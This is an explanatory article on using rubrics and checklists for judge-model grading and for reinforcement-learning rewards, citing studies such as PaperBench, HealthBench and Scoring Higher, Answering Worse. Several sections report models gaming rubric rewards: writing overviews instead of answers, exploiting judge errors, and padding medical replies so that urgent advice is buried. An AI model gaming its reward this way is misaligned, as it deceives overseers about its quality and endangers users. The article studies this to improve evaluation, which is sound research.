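Twelve judge models agreed with each other far more when they used the checklists. Krippendorff's α, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance, rose from 0.09 to 0.48 for summaries and from 0.06 to 0.45 for chat replies. Their agreement with people improved much less. For summaries, the average correlation with human ratings rose from 0.40 to 0.48.

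A small test suggests that that correlation stayed low partly because of the checklist itself or differences between the human raters, not just because of the judges' mistakes. When three people applied the checklist to 20 summaries, their scores had a correlation of 0.69 with the original human ratings. Three large models' checklist scores correlated slightly better with these people's checklist scores, at 0.72 to 0.73.

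Agreement between judges is weak evidence that a rubric measures quality. *OpenBioRQ* (2026), a benchmark of unsolved biomedical questions, replaced broad ratings with fixed criteria written for each question. The correlation between judge models rose from 0.35 to 0.82, but *OpenBioRQ* had not yet compared the judges with human experts. In *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026), a model rewrote the parts of a rubric on which a panel of judge models disagreed. The judges then agreed more with each other, but their agreement with people did not increase.

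Splitting a broad rubric into separate criteria doesn't reliably help. *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement* (2026) reports that splitting slightly improved agreement with people on an essay task that had a complicated scoring guide. But on a test of instruction following, GPT-4o's rank correlation with people fell from 0.536 with a single broad rubric to 0.167 with separate criteria. The paper suggests that the method of combining the criteria may have caused the drop.

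Some criteria are also easier to judge than others. *BenGER* (Nagl, Mayrhofer et al., 2026) had a judge model grade solutions to German law problems on ten aspects, using points instead of yes or no. For 45 solutions, it compared the model's grades with three blind human reviews per solution. The model's total scores correlated at 0.76 with the reviewers' average, and Cohen's κ for pass or fail was 0.60. The reviewers often disagreed with each other, and their highest and lowest grades for a solution differed by an average of 24 points out of 100.

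The judge agreed with people most on whether the result was correct and whether the solution identified the legal issues. It agreed least on formal correctness and terminology. These disagreements hardly affected the totals, because seven aspects tied to the steps of a legal argument carried 90 of the 100 points. Ranking the AI systems by those seven aspects alone gave the same order as the full ranking.

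A more serious problem is that the judge agreed less with people about solutions written by models, which are mostly what judge models grade. On whether the result was correct, the correlation was 0.76 for human-written solutions and 0.62 for model-written ones.

### Eight thousand small checks

Rubrics can also make large pieces of work gradable. *PaperBench* (Starace, Jaffe and colleagues, 2025) asked AI agents to reproduce the experiments in 20 machine-learning papers without using the original code. Each paper's rubric took several weeks to write, with help from one of the paper's authors. Together the rubrics contain 8,316 pass/fail items, each small enough for an expert to check in under 15 minutes.

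Each rubric is a tree in which the paper's main contributions branch into smaller requirements. The judge marks only the items at the ends of the branches, and every other point in the tree gets the weighted average of the scores directly below it. If an item has a quarter of the weight in a branch worth half the paper, it counts for 12.5% of the final score. Separate items cover whether the agent wrote the right code, whether the code ran, and whether the results matched the paper's, so a partly successful attempt can earn some credit.

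An expert could need tens of hours to grade one attempt, whereas OpenAI's o3-mini did it for about $66. Measured against experts' marks, o3-mini scored 0.83 on F1, a measure of accuracy, while random marking scored 0.49. The best agent tested in April 2025 earned 21.0%. A cheaper version of the test marks only the code items, which are easier, but it is a poor substitute for the whole list because o1's scores on the two versions had a correlation of just 0.48.

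HealthBench, OpenAI's test of medical advice, is larger still. *Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) reports that it has 5,000 conversations and about 48,000 criteria written by clinicians. Mahmoud and colleagues compared three leading models of early 2026 with expert graders in medicine and science. The models agreed with the experts about as well as human graders had agreed with each other on HealthBench.

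### Training on the list

Developers also use rubric scores to train models on tasks that have no single right answer. Gunjal and colleagues had a model write 7 to 20 criteria for each question, then trained Qwen2.5-7B with reinforcement learning. The table shows scores on 1,000 HealthBench conversations kept out of training.

| What the judge had when it rated a response | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
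| Nothing extra | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| A rubric written without a reference answer | 32.0% |
| A rubric written from a reference answer | 35.9% |
| A rubric written by people | 34.8% |

The rubric helped, even when the model that wrote it had no reference answer. HealthBench grades by rubric, which may favour this kind of training, but scores on the multiple-choice test GPQA Diamond also improved. In all five rows, though, the judge gave one overall rating from 1 to 10. Gunjal and colleagues also tried adding up separate yes/no marks, but a single rating from a judge that could see the rubric did better overall. The rubric seems to have been more useful as a guide for the judge than as a set of points to add up.

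*Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025) describes a similar method for teaching models to follow instructions. A larger model wrote a checklist for each of 130,000 user requests and scored responses from 0 to 100 on every item. Small programs also checked some items, such as whether a text contained a required word. This training raised the share of requests in one benchmark for which Qwen2.5-7B met every requirement from 71.4% to 75.3%. Training with the same judge but no checklists lowered it from 71.4% to 70.3%.

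One request was for a Spanish translation of "Hello how are you doing?" Without a checklist, the judge gave 100 points to both a correct translation and a garbled mixture of languages. With the checklist, it gave the correct translation 95.2 and the garbled one 0. Checklist training was the only method tested that improved scores on all five benchmarks, although training with a conventional reward model, which scores whole responses, produced a much larger gain on one of them.

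### What the list doesn't ask

Early in that project, models learned to raise their checklist scores by writing an overview of a response instead of the response itself. The researchers fixed this by adding a requirement to every checklist that the response address the request directly and without irrelevant material.

Mahmoud and colleagues found two ways in which a model can exploit a rubric, one of which is to take advantage of the judge's mistakes. They trained Qwen2.5-7B on medical questions with GPT-4o mini as the judge, and regularly checked which criteria the judge had newly begun to mark as met. Three stronger models unanimously rejected 39% of these marks at first and 65% by the end of training. The most common mistake was to pass a criterion that required two things when the response contained only one. With a much better judge, the rejection rate stayed between 15% and 21%.

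The other way is to exploit what the rubric leaves out. The three stronger models compared answers the model gave before and after it was trained with the better judge. They preferred the trained model's answers on 85.8% of questions when they were shown the rubric, but preferred the original model's answers on 78.4% when they weren't. On a seven-point scale, completeness rose by 1.07 points after training, while factual correctness fell by 0.85 and conciseness by 2.91.

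Mahmoud and colleagues suspect that the balance of the criteria caused the decline. In a sample of 500 rubrics, 90.2% of the weight went to criteria that rewarded responses for including something, and only 8.6% went to checking whether claims were true or penalising unwanted content. Listing the facts an answer should contain is much easier than listing every way it could mislead. The researchers didn't test whether a different balance would prevent the decline.

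Asking a model to write more criteria doesn't fully solve this. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) reports that models working from source documents found most of the criteria experts had used, but dropped many when they cut the list to a practical length. Xia, Xu and Shi (2026), in *Intra-Rubric Reward Divergence*, instead use overall preferences between responses to identify qualities the rubric has missed. They report generally better responses in chat, science and medicine.

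Other methods are meant to make the list harder to exploit. *RubricArmor* (2026) repairs faults in rubrics before training begins. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) randomly leaves out some criteria at each training step, so the model never trains on the same rubric twice.

### When points can be bought back

Even a complete list can give the wrong result when the marks are added up. *Not All Criteria Matter* (2026) gives an example in which one response names Paris as the capital of France and another names the wrong city. If all criteria have equal weight, the wrong response can score higher by including a heading and a friendly closing.

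Unequal weights reduce the problem but don't remove it. One of Gunjal and colleagues' rubrics covers a question about treating a patient whose blood is dangerously acidic. A formula gives a total of 780 units of sodium bicarbonate, but the reference answer recommends only about 150 in the first four hours. The rubric's positive weights add up to 22, and a lenient judge could still give 12 points, or 55%, to a response that calculated the total correctly but recommended giving all of it at once.

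*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) shows the effect of training a model on such sums. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B on medical rubrics, then scored it on HealthBench rubrics of the same general kind and on separate criteria written by physicians. The physicians' criteria mostly concern whether the response gets the important decision right for that user.

| Training reward | Rubric score | Physicians' separate criteria |
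|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Weighted sum with different weights | 32.0 | 25.3 |
| Weighted sum with shorter answers | 30.4 | 27.1 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 33.8 | 34.9 |
| Same criteria, one overall rating | 34.9 | 36.7 |
| Rewritten groups with failure conditions | 35.0 | 36.8 |

The model trained on the weighted sum responded to "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters. The response failed both of the physicians' criteria, one of which was that the advice to seek care should not be buried in a long text.

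The researchers could see the incentive before training started. They edited the original model's answers to 300 medical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without discussing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the most important advice lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as a harmless rewording changed it.

All-or-nothing groups change this incentive. Suppose a group has three criteria of equal weight, and the model meets them independently with probabilities of 0.9, 0.9 and 0.2. If the marks are simply added up, raising any of the probabilities by 0.1 increases the expected reward by the same amount, so the model has no reason to work on the hard criterion. If the group counts only when all three are met, the expected reward is proportional to

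0.9 × 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.162

Raising one of the easy probabilities to 1 increases this to 0.180. Raising the hard one to 0.3 increases it to 0.243, a gain 4.5 times as large.

Giving partial credit for each group worked about as well as strict grouping, and so did a single overall rating, so the strictness may not be what helped. None of these versions gave points for a criterion on its own, but even the best recovered less than 40% of the loss. Failure conditions, which cover faults missing from the original list, added only about two points. Therefore, neither adding up points for separate criteria nor the missing criteria fully explain the decline.

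The decline also depends on the task. On separate quality criteria, weighted-sum training lowered scores by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in writing. The researchers don't know why writing improved.

Scoring each criterion separately also causes problems when one makes sense only if another is met. In the bicarbonate example, a response might explain why doctors give only part of the dose at first, then recommend the full dose anyway, and still earn points for the explanation. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) records which criteria depend on others and reduces the credit when a prerequisite is missing. This gave better results than either a simple sum or a rule that cancels the credit completely.

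The choice of weights often matters less when the aim is to rank models over many tasks. *BankerToolBench* (2026), a test of investment-banking work, originally used weights of 1, 3, 5 and 10. Its ranking of models stayed fairly stable when the researchers changed the weights to 1, 9, 25 and 100, or tripled the weight of one category at a time. But a stable ranking doesn't mean that the score for any single piece of work is right. A bank still has to decide which faults would make a report unacceptable to send to a client.

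### Comparing two whole answers

Some qualities are hard to divide into criteria. Lee and colleagues point out that the first half of a long text may be clear and the second half confusing, so neither "yes" nor "no" is a good answer to "Is the text clear?" Judgement, such as knowing what to leave out, is also hard to divide into criteria.

Pairwise comparison avoids the need to list such qualities. The judge picks the better of two responses to the same request, so it can penalise a fault that nobody thought to write down, such as urgent advice buried in a long answer. In Mahmoud and colleagues' medical model, comparisons without a rubric revealed the decline that the rubric score had hidden.

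Comparing two responses doesn't show whether either is good enough to use, and the number of judgements grows quickly as responses are added. Comparing every pair among 12 responses takes 66 judgements, while scoring each response separately takes 12.

Judges can also disagree sharply about which response is better. In *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse*, two judge models, given no rubric, compared science answers from before and after weighted-sum training. GPT-5.6-Luna preferred the original model's answers 90.3% of the time, and DeepSeek V4 Pro preferred them 1.2%. Their choices don't show which qualities caused the disagreement, but judgements on separate criteria might have.

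A judge can also combine the two methods by using a checklist while it compares two responses. *Are Checklists Really Useful for Automatic Evaluation of Generative Tasks?* (2025) found that using checklists selectively tended to improve pairwise comparisons, but helped less consistently when judges scored responses one at a time.
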